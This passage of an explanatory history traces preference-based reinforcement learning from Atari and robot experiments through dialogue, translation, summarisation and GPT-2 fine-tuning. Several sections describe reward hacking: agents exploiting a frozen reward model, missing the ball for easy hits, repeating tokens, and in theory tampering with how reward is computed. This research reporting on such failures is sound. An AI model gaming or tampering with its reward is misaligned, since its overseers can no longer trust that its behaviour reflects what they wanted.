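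Even so, Rahtz succeeded on all three of his tasks, and his Pong agent learned to beat the computer every time. In 2020, Cody Wild did most of the work of adapting Rahtz's code to other environments and learning algorithms for researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for diagnosing faults in such methods, also tested the 2017 method. The comparisons in *DERAIL* and for Rahtz's Pong agent came from the true reward, so neither experiment tested how well people could teach.

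A later and simpler version, *DIY RLHF*, did use human judgments to teach an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Labelling and training together took less than 30 minutes, and a second round of training nearly stopped the cart from drifting to the left. The same program did less well on Atari games. In Donkey Kong, the agent learned to move to the right, towards the first ladder, but got stuck halfway. In Pong, it learned to move its paddle towards the bottom of the screen. The developers thought both agents probably needed more training.

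## How did the method fare on harder games and control tasks after 2017?

In 2018, Ibarz and five colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, tried the method on harder Atari games. One was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring anything. An agent that acts at random almost never reaches the key, and comparisons help little. If both clips show the agent falling off the same ledge, the judge has no useful basis for choosing one, and the reward model learns nothing about the key. Ibarz and colleagues also pointed out that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They therefore had the agent start by learning from a person who could already play.

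### Starting from demonstrations

An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the tester.
2. The agent plays the game, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. In some runs, the program adds 1,000 more comparisons without asking the judge. It pairs each of the agent's clips with a random clip of the tester's play and records the tester's clip as the better one.
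4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
5. The agent plays for 50 million steps. After every 100,000 steps, the judge compares some clips of its latest play and the reward model trains again.

The policy used a version of DQN, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. To make it imitate the tester, Ibarz and colleagues added a penalty for every state s in the demonstrations, where the tester chose action e:

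penalty = highest value of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, e)

The term m(a) is 0 for the tester's action and 1 for any other, so the penalty is zero only when the agent values the tester's action at least 1 higher than every other action. If the agent values the tester's jump at 2 and running at 1.5, the penalty is 2.5 − 2, or 0.5. The penalty applied throughout training, so the agent stayed close to the tester's style of play even where that style was poor.

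### Nine games

Ibarz and colleagues used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. They tested the method with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. They estimated that a person could make 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 would take about nine hours, but most runs used synthetic feedback instead.

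Demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and in six games even with the smallest budget of comparisons. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest budget outscored one with the largest budget and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved the results significantly. The exception was Enduro, where demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. The tester was weak at the game, and every trained agent played it better.

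The table compares agents that learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons, plus the automatic ones, with agents that received the game's own score. Both groups also had the demonstrations.

| Game | Learned reward | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
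| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents in the first column did well considering that the judge saw less than 1% of their play. They still scored far below the tester on the three new games. The tester averaged about 71,000 on Hero, 33,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 72,000 on Private Eye.

The method did worst on Seaquest, partly because comparisons show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air. Surfacing with a full load of divers earns far more than shooting, but a judge comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one comparing 10 and 100. The agent never learned to surface, because what it gained from extra time shooting outweighed the small penalty for losing the game.

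### Contractors as judges

Ibarz and colleagues also ran each game with feedback from contractors who knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Human feedback beat synthetic feedback only on BeamRider. The two did about equally well in most games, but human feedback was clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors gave more credit for hitting the ball than for scoring. The agent sometimes learned to miss the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised the agent for dying, which loses no points in the game, and it became passive. The contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that earned approval but made no progress. Random mistakes in the feedback did little harm in most games but a good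 deal in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rewarding partial progress in the same way had helped agents in Enduro and the Ant task a year earlier. Together, the results suggest that such hints can either help or hurt, though with one human run per setting, chance may account for some of the difference. The game's score is also an imperfect measure here, because an agent that avoids dying may be doing what its judge asked for even if it scores poorly, though no judge wanted an agent that drops the ball on purpose.

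The researchers could trace these failures because they measured how closely the learned reward followed the true one. A reviewer had noted that the 2017 paper lacked this measurement. The two rewards agreed well in most games with synthetic feedback, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. With human feedback, they disagreed in the three games where the agents did badly.

### Training against a frozen reward model

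In another test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although starting with a finished reward model should have made training easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose steeply while its true score collapsed.

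The offline Pong agent of 2017 had failed in a similar way, but its reward model had learned only from the play of an untrained agent. These reward models had learned from thousands of comparisons spread over the whole training of a successful agent. The judge was a program that made no mistakes, so wrong answers can't explain the failure either. The learned rewards were roughly right over long stretches but often badly timed over short ones. If a reward model gives credit just before a door opens, for example, an agent could collect it repeatedly by approaching the door and backing away. The first agent's judge would have rated this trick poorly, and the researchers did see scores dip and then recover during ordinary training. The new agent's reward model was frozen, so no new judgments could correct the agent's behavior.

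A reward model that worked for one agent is still an incomplete description of the task. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that continued human feedback can prevent it in Atari games. Reward hacking also occurred when OpenAI trained language models to summarise.

### The reward modelling agenda

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Jan Leike and others at DeepMind set out a plan for taking the method beyond games. The plan keeps the 2017 separation between learning the goal and learning how to achieve it, so when an agent misbehaves, developers can check which of the two went wrong. Unlike a trainer using COACH, the user doesn't need to know which actions lead to a good result.

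The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that judging a result is easier than producing it, at least for many of the tasks people care about. Leike's team illustrated the second assumption with the standard computer science problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one is quick. They accepted that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving it, unless the machine also has to explain its answer.

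People cannot judge some results unaided because they are too technical, such as machine code, or too slow to appear, such as the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For these cases, they proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. A user training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for instance, would otherwise have to read every draft. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People could train each assistant by ordinary reward modelling, because its task is simpler than writing a novel. Christiano had hoped for something similar when he imagined Arthur helping Hugh to oversee a more capable successor.

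The assistants have to cover everything that matters, since the agent may do anything at all with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike's team also didn't know whether an assistant's mistakes would grow from one generation to the next. They presented all this as a direction for research that might fail, and listed five obstacles:

- People may be unable to supply enough feedback at a reasonable cost.
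- The reward model has to be right about situations that the agent has never visited, including dangerous ones.
- The agent may exploit errors in the reward model or tamper with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World has a flaw that lets players run their own code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.
- Some mistakes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient, so the agent can't learn about them by trial and error.
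- An agent may fail to learn the right behaviour even from a correct reward function.

The researchers thought the approach's greatest weakness was possibly that agents could exploit errors in the learned reward, and they used the frozen-reward test to illustrate this. The first remedy they discussed was to keep collecting feedback during training. They left aside the question of whose preferences an agent should learn.

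### PEBBLE

Research on simulated robots concentrated on the first obstacle, the amount of feedback. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two changes to the 2017 method. Before asking any questions, their agent spends 10,000 steps exploring without a goal. It earns a reward for being in a state s that is unlike those it has seen before:

reward = log (distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

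The first clips the judge sees therefore show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Exploration achieves this without the expert demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues had used.

The 2017 algorithms discarded each batch of experience after learning from it, partly because its predicted rewards would soon be out of date. PEBBLE's other change was to keep all experience and recalculate its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from the same experience many times. The DQN agents of 2018 had in effect done this already by recalculating rewards each time they reused stored experience, although their designers emphasized it less.

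On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons, it did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks.

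The authors then acted as judges themselves, for at most an hour per task. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 team had used 900, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a chosen leg with 200. A two-legged Walker trained on the benchmark's own reward had reached the maximum score by walking on one leg, and the authors taught it to use both with 200 comparisons. These are large reductions, but the judges had designed the method and knew what kind of answers it needed. They also showed the results only in pictures and videos and did not measure success.

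### Simulated judges and people

Later that year, a group including all three of PEBBLE's authors turned to the judges. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, explain that testing every new algorithm with real people would be too slow, but that a program which never makes mistakes is unrealistic. Their benchmark therefore includes simulated judges with human failings. The starting point is a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

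P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B))))

S is the total true reward of a clip, with each step counting γ times as much as the one after it. A judge with a very large β and γ = 1 always picks the better clip. Setting β to 1 makes the judge inconsistent when two clips are close. Setting γ to 0.9 makes the judge short-sighted, so that an event ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the final step. Of three further judges, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one calls a tie when the clips are similar, and one skips the question when neither clip shows anything good.

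PEBBLE beat the rebuilt 2017 method on most of the four tasks, but both methods often did badly when the judge was inconsistent or was wrong 10% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because Ibarz and colleagues had measured error rates of up to about 10% in contractors. Ties and skipped questions did not cause similar harm, and they helped on the hardest walking task.

B-Pref made it easy to compare algorithms and to publish without involving any people. Researchers tested *RIME* (2024), a method designed to cope with wrong answers, on the benchmark's simulated judges. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds judges whose mistakes depend on what the clips show, for instance on how similar they are. It leaves measuring how often people make such mistakes to future studies.

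A simulated judge calculates its answers from a true reward, so it can only judge tasks where someone has already written one. Like the earlier tests without people, tests with simulated judges can show how many answers an algorithm needs, but not whether people would give those answers. They may also underestimate how well people would judge some tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that when points are rare, most clips contain few or none, so a program that adds up points has little basis for comparing them. A person might still see which agent was making progress.

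Direct comparisons suggest that agents often do almost as well with human feedback as with a scripted judge when people know what the task rewards. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on human comparisons averaged 75.5 over seven sets of recorded robot behaviour, against 78.6 with a scripted judge. Four people without a robotics background judged the robot-arm tasks, where the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same scores. The largest difference was on a walking task, where agents scored 108.1 with the scripted judge and 90.8 with human feedback.

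Some researchers who work with human participants have gone back to asking for scores instead of comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had participants rate single runs on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and used only the order of the ratings. Participants reported a low mental workload. They also cite a 2024 study in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons, which contradicts the usual reason for preferring comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collects scores in real time but turns them into comparisons, because people's scores drift.

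### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have now used comparisons to train physical robots on household tasks. *SENIOR* (2025) picks pairs of clips with clearly different motions, which are easier to judge, and reports results on four real tasks and six simulated ones. The strongest results from human comparisons come from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), by Torne, Mahajan and colleagues at Stanford. One attempt at serving toast might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which is better overall, just as it is hard for a doctor to weigh tumour size against side effects. The Stanford team therefore had judges compare two videos on several separate criteria, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. In the toast task, judges could name their own criteria.

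A single reward model, built on a pretrained model that handles images and text, takes the name of a criterion and scores an attempt on that criterion. The policy learns to imitate past attempts labeled with their scores. At test time, a user can then ask for high scores on every criterion, even in combinations that no recorded attempt achieved. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per task.

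| Task | Several criteria | One overall comparison | Imitating successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Serving toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

For the new method, judges compared 239 to 325 pairs of videos per task on several criteria. The method in the second column used 800 to 1,625 pairs, so a lack of answers doesn't explain its lower scores. The cube task favors the new method because it was designed to test whether users could redirect a trained robot, which a single overall score doesn't allow. Without that task, the averages are 73% for the new method, 39% for overall comparisons and 40% for imitation. The new method still has a large advantage, but overall comparisons, the kind of question asked in 2017, do no better than imitation.

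Other recent robots learn from different kinds of human judgment. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had one expert score a robot's peeling for thickness and overall quality. Fine-tuning on those scores improved performance by up to 40%, and the robot succeeded in all ten trials with each of cucumbers, apples and potatoes. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the preferences come from moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. Average success on five real tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of steps in which a person controlled the robot fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

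The largest project uses comparisons without human judges. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Their program follows fixed rules, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one that is partly rewound. Ibarz and colleagues had also generated comparisons by rule when they ranked the tester's clips above the agent's. Robots trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. People's wishes enter only through the written instruction and the recorded examples of success, so the reward model can detect whether a robot has done the task but has learned little about how anyone would like it done.

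## How was human feedback used on text before large language models?

Researchers in dialogue, translation and summarisation were training systems on human judgments well before OpenAI applied the Atari method to language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF back to preference-based reinforcement learning, but the work on text has a partly separate history. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) covers that work in a survey of 95 papers. Text had no true score, unlike the games and simulated robots, because a sentence has many good translations and a conversation can go well in many ways.

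### Spoken dialogue systems

Around 2000, callers could ask NJFun, an experimental telephone service at AT&T, for things to do in New Jersey. The system had to find out what activity a caller wanted, where and at what time of day, and its speech recognition often made errors. It could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and it could confirm an answer or move on. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) identified 42 situations with two options each, which makes about 4.4 trillion possible policies. The team, which included Michael Kearns of the Cobot project, used reinforcement learning to choose a policy because designers disagreed about which was best.

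First, 54 people made 311 calls to a version of NJFun that picked its options at random. The researchers used these calls to estimate how callers respond to each option, and calculated the best policy from the estimates. The reward was 1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. When 21 other people tried the new policy, the success rate rose from 52% to 64%, an increase just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

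Callers also rated each call "good", "so-so" or "bad", but NJFun did not learn from these ratings. Training improved NJFun on what its designers measured, but it did not raise the callers' ratings. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating was 0.18 before training and 0.11 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Marilyn Walker, another member of the team, built callers' opinions into the reward. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes ELVIS, which read people's email to them over the telephone. After each of 219 calls, the caller filled in a survey about how well ELVIS had worked. Walker then fitted a formula that predicted the survey total from measurements of the call, each converted to a common scale:

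satisfaction = 0.27 × task completed + 0.54 × speech recognition accuracy − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

A rejection was a message from ELVIS telling the caller that it hadn't understood. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction. The satisfaction it predicted for each call became the reward at the end of that call, and reinforcement learning found the policy with the highest expected reward. Six new users made 18 calls to test this policy, which did significantly better than choosing at random.

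The formula was a reward model fitted to human judgments, eight years before TAMER, but it scored whole calls from four measurements and did not use the words spoken. It also had a flaw typical of learned rewards, because it gave rejections a positive weight, so an agent could in principle raise its score by claiming more often not to have understood. ELVIS couldn't do this because it chose only how to lead the conversation, read messages and summarise folders.

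In Japan, Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues (2010) worked on a program meant to be a good listener rather than to complete a task. They recorded conversations between people, collected satisfaction ratings for them, and used the ratings to train the part of the program that chooses the kind of remark to make next, such as a question or an expression of sympathy.

In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami objected to using ratings of conversations as rewards, because reinforcement learning adds and averages rewards as though the gaps between ratings were equal. Their method kept only the order of the ratings. It adjusted a reward function until the total reward for each conversation ranked pairs of conversations as the ratings did, and it outperformed a method that used the ratings directly as rewards. However, annotators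 often disagreed. When two of them rated the same conversations, they agreed on which of a pair was better only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tested the method only on recorded conversations.

### One rating per translation

By 2016, researchers were training translation systems by reinforcement learning on BLEU, a score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with one written by a person. This requires a human translation of every training sentence. Letting users rate the translations they receive would be cheaper, but each user sees only one translation and can't rate the alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler finds out only what the chosen machine pays.

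In July 2017, a month after the Atari paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber posted *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They combined a neural translation system with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm that Christiano's team used for Atari. A program supplied the ratings, and the system improved even when the researchers made them coarse, skewed and erratic to imitate those of real people. They called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", about four years before the phrase became the name of a method.

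Ratings from real users were harder to learn from than simulated ones. Julia Kreutzer and others trained a translator on 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site had given to about 70,000 product titles, but the translator did not improve. The same kind of method had worked with simulated ratings, so they suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

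In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested how consistently people judge translations. They used 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, two for each sentence. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose the better of each pair or stated no preference. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each person judged them the same way both times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

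| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between people, after adjusting each person's scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| How easy people found the task (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

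The adjustment in the second row measures each rating against that person's own average and spread, so that a strict rater's 3 can count the same as a generous rater's 4. People agreed with themselves more often when comparing translations than when rating them, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. They found comparisons hard when the two translations were similar or equally bad. When rating, they struggled to weigh one kind of error against another.

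These results don't support a general rule that comparisons are more consistent, although Christiano and colleagues had found them to be so for clips of games and robots. Differences between the two tasks could explain this. A five-point scale for translations has a fairly stable meaning, and the translations came from fixed systems, so raters didn't have to adjust their standards to an improving agent. The 2017 claim was also based on less measurement than its influence suggests. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes that line of work for never evaluating the reliability of comparisons. This is slightly unfair, because Ibarz and colleagues had measured how often their contractors were wrong.

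Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model to predict the adjusted ratings and another, using the Bradley-Terry model, to predict the comparisons. They took the second approach from Christiano and colleagues, so by 2018 the work on text was no longer fully independent. To keep the models from memorising the few human judgments, they added 90,000 translations with computed scores. On new translations, predicted reward correlated only weakly with a standard measure of translation quality, at 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

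Even so, both reward models improved a translator that had never trained on TED talks. Its BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, raised it to 27.5. As in the Atari work, the reward model helped because it could score any number of new attempts. Training on human translations of the talks would have raised the score by about 7 points, but the researchers had over 150,000 of those.

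### The KL penalty

A translation system trained with a weak reward model may learn to produce sentences that the reward model scores too highly. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced this risk by sampling mostly translations to which their system already gave a high probability. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had proposed a more systematic solution seven months before the Atari paper.

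The researchers worked with melodies. A neural network trained on 30,000 songs could predict the next note, but the tunes it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes were in repetitions that went on too long. The researchers wrote a reward function based on a composition textbook. It gave points for things like staying in key and repeating a motif, and subtracted 100 points for repeating a note too often. These rules describe only a small part of what makes a melody. When the researchers trained the network on this reward alone, it learned to follow the rules but lost the rest of what it had learned from the songs. The original network gave the retrained network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

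The same can happen with text. If a reward model gives cheerful words high scores and a generator is trained only on those scores, nothing in its training keeps its sentences grammatical, and it may get the highest score by repeating "wonderful".

The solution was to keep a frozen copy of the original model and charge the new one for moving away from it. If p is the original model's probability distribution over sequences and q is the new model's, training maximises:

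(average reward under q) / c − KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p) = sum over all sequences x of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

The second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to sequences that were unlikely under the original. The constant c sets the balance, and a larger c keeps the new model closer to the original.

Suppose a model produces a single token (a word or note), and the original model produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and c is 1.

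| New model's chance of B | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.105 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.609 | −0.609 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose B. With it, the best policy chooses B about 40% of the time. In general, the best q(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(reward / c), so the reward adjusts the original probabilities instead of replacing them. Lowering c from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of B to 65%. If the original model had chosen B only once in a thousand times, as it might with a nonsense word, a reward of 1 with c at 1 would raise that only to about 0.27%. A reward of 7 would raise it above 50%, so a large enough error in the reward can still overcome the penalty.

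Jaques and colleagues took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a given policy. The KL penalty is always measured from the original model. TRPO, the algorithm used to train the simulated robots in 2017, instead limits how far each update can move the policy from the one just before it, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

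The penalty worked well in the melody experiment. One version cut overlong repetition from 63% of notes to 0.02%, and its notes stayed more probable under the original model than those of the network trained on reward alone. Listeners recruited online compared pairs of melodies and significantly preferred those from all three versions of the method to those from the original network. Their judgments did not affect training, because the reward came entirely from the written rules.

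A second experiment, which generated molecules that might make good drugs, showed a limit of the KL penalty. A model could exploit the reward by writing "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. Even then, the trained model favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one measure of drug quality fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty discourages outputs that the original model would rarely produce, so it did little when the reward overvalued carbon, which was already very likely under that model.

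In 2019, Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. "Batch" means the program learned from a fixed collection of conversations, and "implicit" means people revealed their preferences in how they responded, without being asked for a rating. The penalty is especially useful here because the program can't try an unusual sentence and see how someone reacts. OpenAI used a KL penalty on GPT-2 the same year. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) cites the dialog paper alongside the melody work.

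### A learned reward for summaries

Summarisation had its own version of BLEU, called ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Researchers commonly used it as a reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings that another group had collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary written by a person and four by machines, and five people had rated each summary. The correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was under 0.3. Only about 40% of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were good according to people, so a system trained to raise its ROUGE score was often rewarded for summaries that people didn't consider good.

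Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on the same ratings. It used BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text, to process the article and the summary, and needed no human-written summary for comparison. They trained one version to predict each rating directly. For the other, they turned the five ratings for each article into ten comparisons and fitted the Bradley-Terry model. On summaries held out from training, the correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for the version trained on ratings and 0.51 for the one trained on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues had found the reverse, that ratings were easier to learn from, but their comparisons came from separate judgments by other people. Böhm and colleagues used the same ratings for both versions, so the small difference concerns only how best to train the model.

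The clearest test changed only the reward of an existing summarisation system. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the system averaged 2.20 out of 3 when trained on the learned reward, compared with 1.75 when trained on ROUGE. They rated the learned-reward version's summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version's higher for 15%, although the learned-reward version had lower ROUGE scores. In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, and another system trained on the learned reward scored higher than two strong rival systems. The samples were small, but both differences were statistically significant.

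The learned reward was not enough by itself, so Böhm and colleagues capped the length of summaries in the first system and added a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences in the second. Reinforcement learning controlled only which sentences to take from the article, which left little room to exploit the reward model with nonsense. In the first system, a separate network then rewrote the chosen sentences and could introduce errors that the reward did not prevent. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

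Böhm and colleagues turned comparisons into scores with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used in their 2017 paper, and trained a policy on those scores, but they did not cite that paper. They credited Kreutzer's work on translation and Ng and Russell's on inverse reinforcement learning.

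## How was the method carried over to fine-tuning language models?

OpenAI first used the 2017 method on a general-purpose language model in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on people's choices between texts. They took the reward model from the Atari work and the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues' work on melodies and dialogue. Three of the eight co-authors (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) had also co-written the 2017 paper.

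### Reasons for moving to language

Researchers applied the method to language models partly for safety reasons. People explain complicated wishes in words, and several plans for supervising very capable systems relied on people and machines talking to each other. In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the system. Recursive reward modelling needs assistants that can explain what they have found. These plans were hard to test on agents that only played Pong. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and gives "don't lie" as an example of a rule that a learned reward could bring into training.

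The other motive was to make language models more useful. Supervised training uses only human-written text, so it does little to correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues from its own words. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, but it needs a reward, and formulas such as ROUGE were poor substitutes for a reader's opinion.

### Choosing the best of four

GPT-2 predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. This already makes it a policy, in which the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action. Ziegler and colleagues used a version with 774 million parameters and trained it as follows:

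1. GPT-2 writes four responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the best one.
2. Supervised learning fits a reward model to these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a copy of GPT-2 to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original.
4. In the online runs, labellers also judge responses from the latest policy, and the program retrains the reward model 19 more times at intervals.

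Much of a labeller's time goes on reading the prompt, which may be a long article. Offering four responses instead of two gets more out of each reading. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model to four options. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the labeller picks response b, then:

loss = −average of log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃)) + exp(r(x, y₄)))]

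Suppose the reward model scores one response at 1 and the other three at 0. It then assigns a 48% chance to the labeller picking the first response and 17% to each of the others. The loss is 0.74 if the labeller picks the first and 1.74 if the labeller picks any other. If all four scores were equal, the loss would be 1.39 whichever response the labeller picked.

In an earlier version of the project, labellers had given ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy improved. Careless work was also hard to catch, because many honest scores were 7s and 8s and a labeller could pass the checks by giving mostly those scores.

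The reward model was another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produced a score instead of a prediction. Because it started from GPT-2, it already contained a good deal of information about language and needed to learn only what the labellers liked. The team tried to use one network as both policy and reward model to save computation, but never got it to work. The policy trained on 2 million responses, while there were at most 60,000 human choices, and repeating those choices often enough to match the policy's training made the network memorise them.

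### Training with PPO

To train the policy, Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that John Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in July 2017. Like TRPO, which had trained the simulated robots, it limits how far one update can move the policy, but with a much simpler calculation. For each token in a response, PPO compares the token's probability under the policy being trained with its probability under the policy that wrote the response:

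ratio = new probability / old probability

It then maximises the smaller of these two quantities, where A is an estimate of the token's advantage:

ratio × A and (ratio, kept between 0.8 and 1.2) × A

If a token had a probability of 10% at the start of a round and turned out better than expected, raising its probability above 12% in that round brings no further gain. This follows from the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the starting probability. Each round used 512 or 1,024 responses, so 2 million responses were enough for thousands of rounds.

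The KL penalty limited the drift over all these rounds. The reward for a whole response was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π is the policy, ρ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose a target distance and let the program adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per round when the policy was too far away and lowering it when too close. The target for cheerful text was a KL divergence of 10. Over 24 tokens, this means the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, about one and a half times the probability that the original model would have given it.

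The penalty also helped define the task. Labellers judged how happy or how vivid a text was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test with a simulated judge, a model trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Happy and descriptive stories

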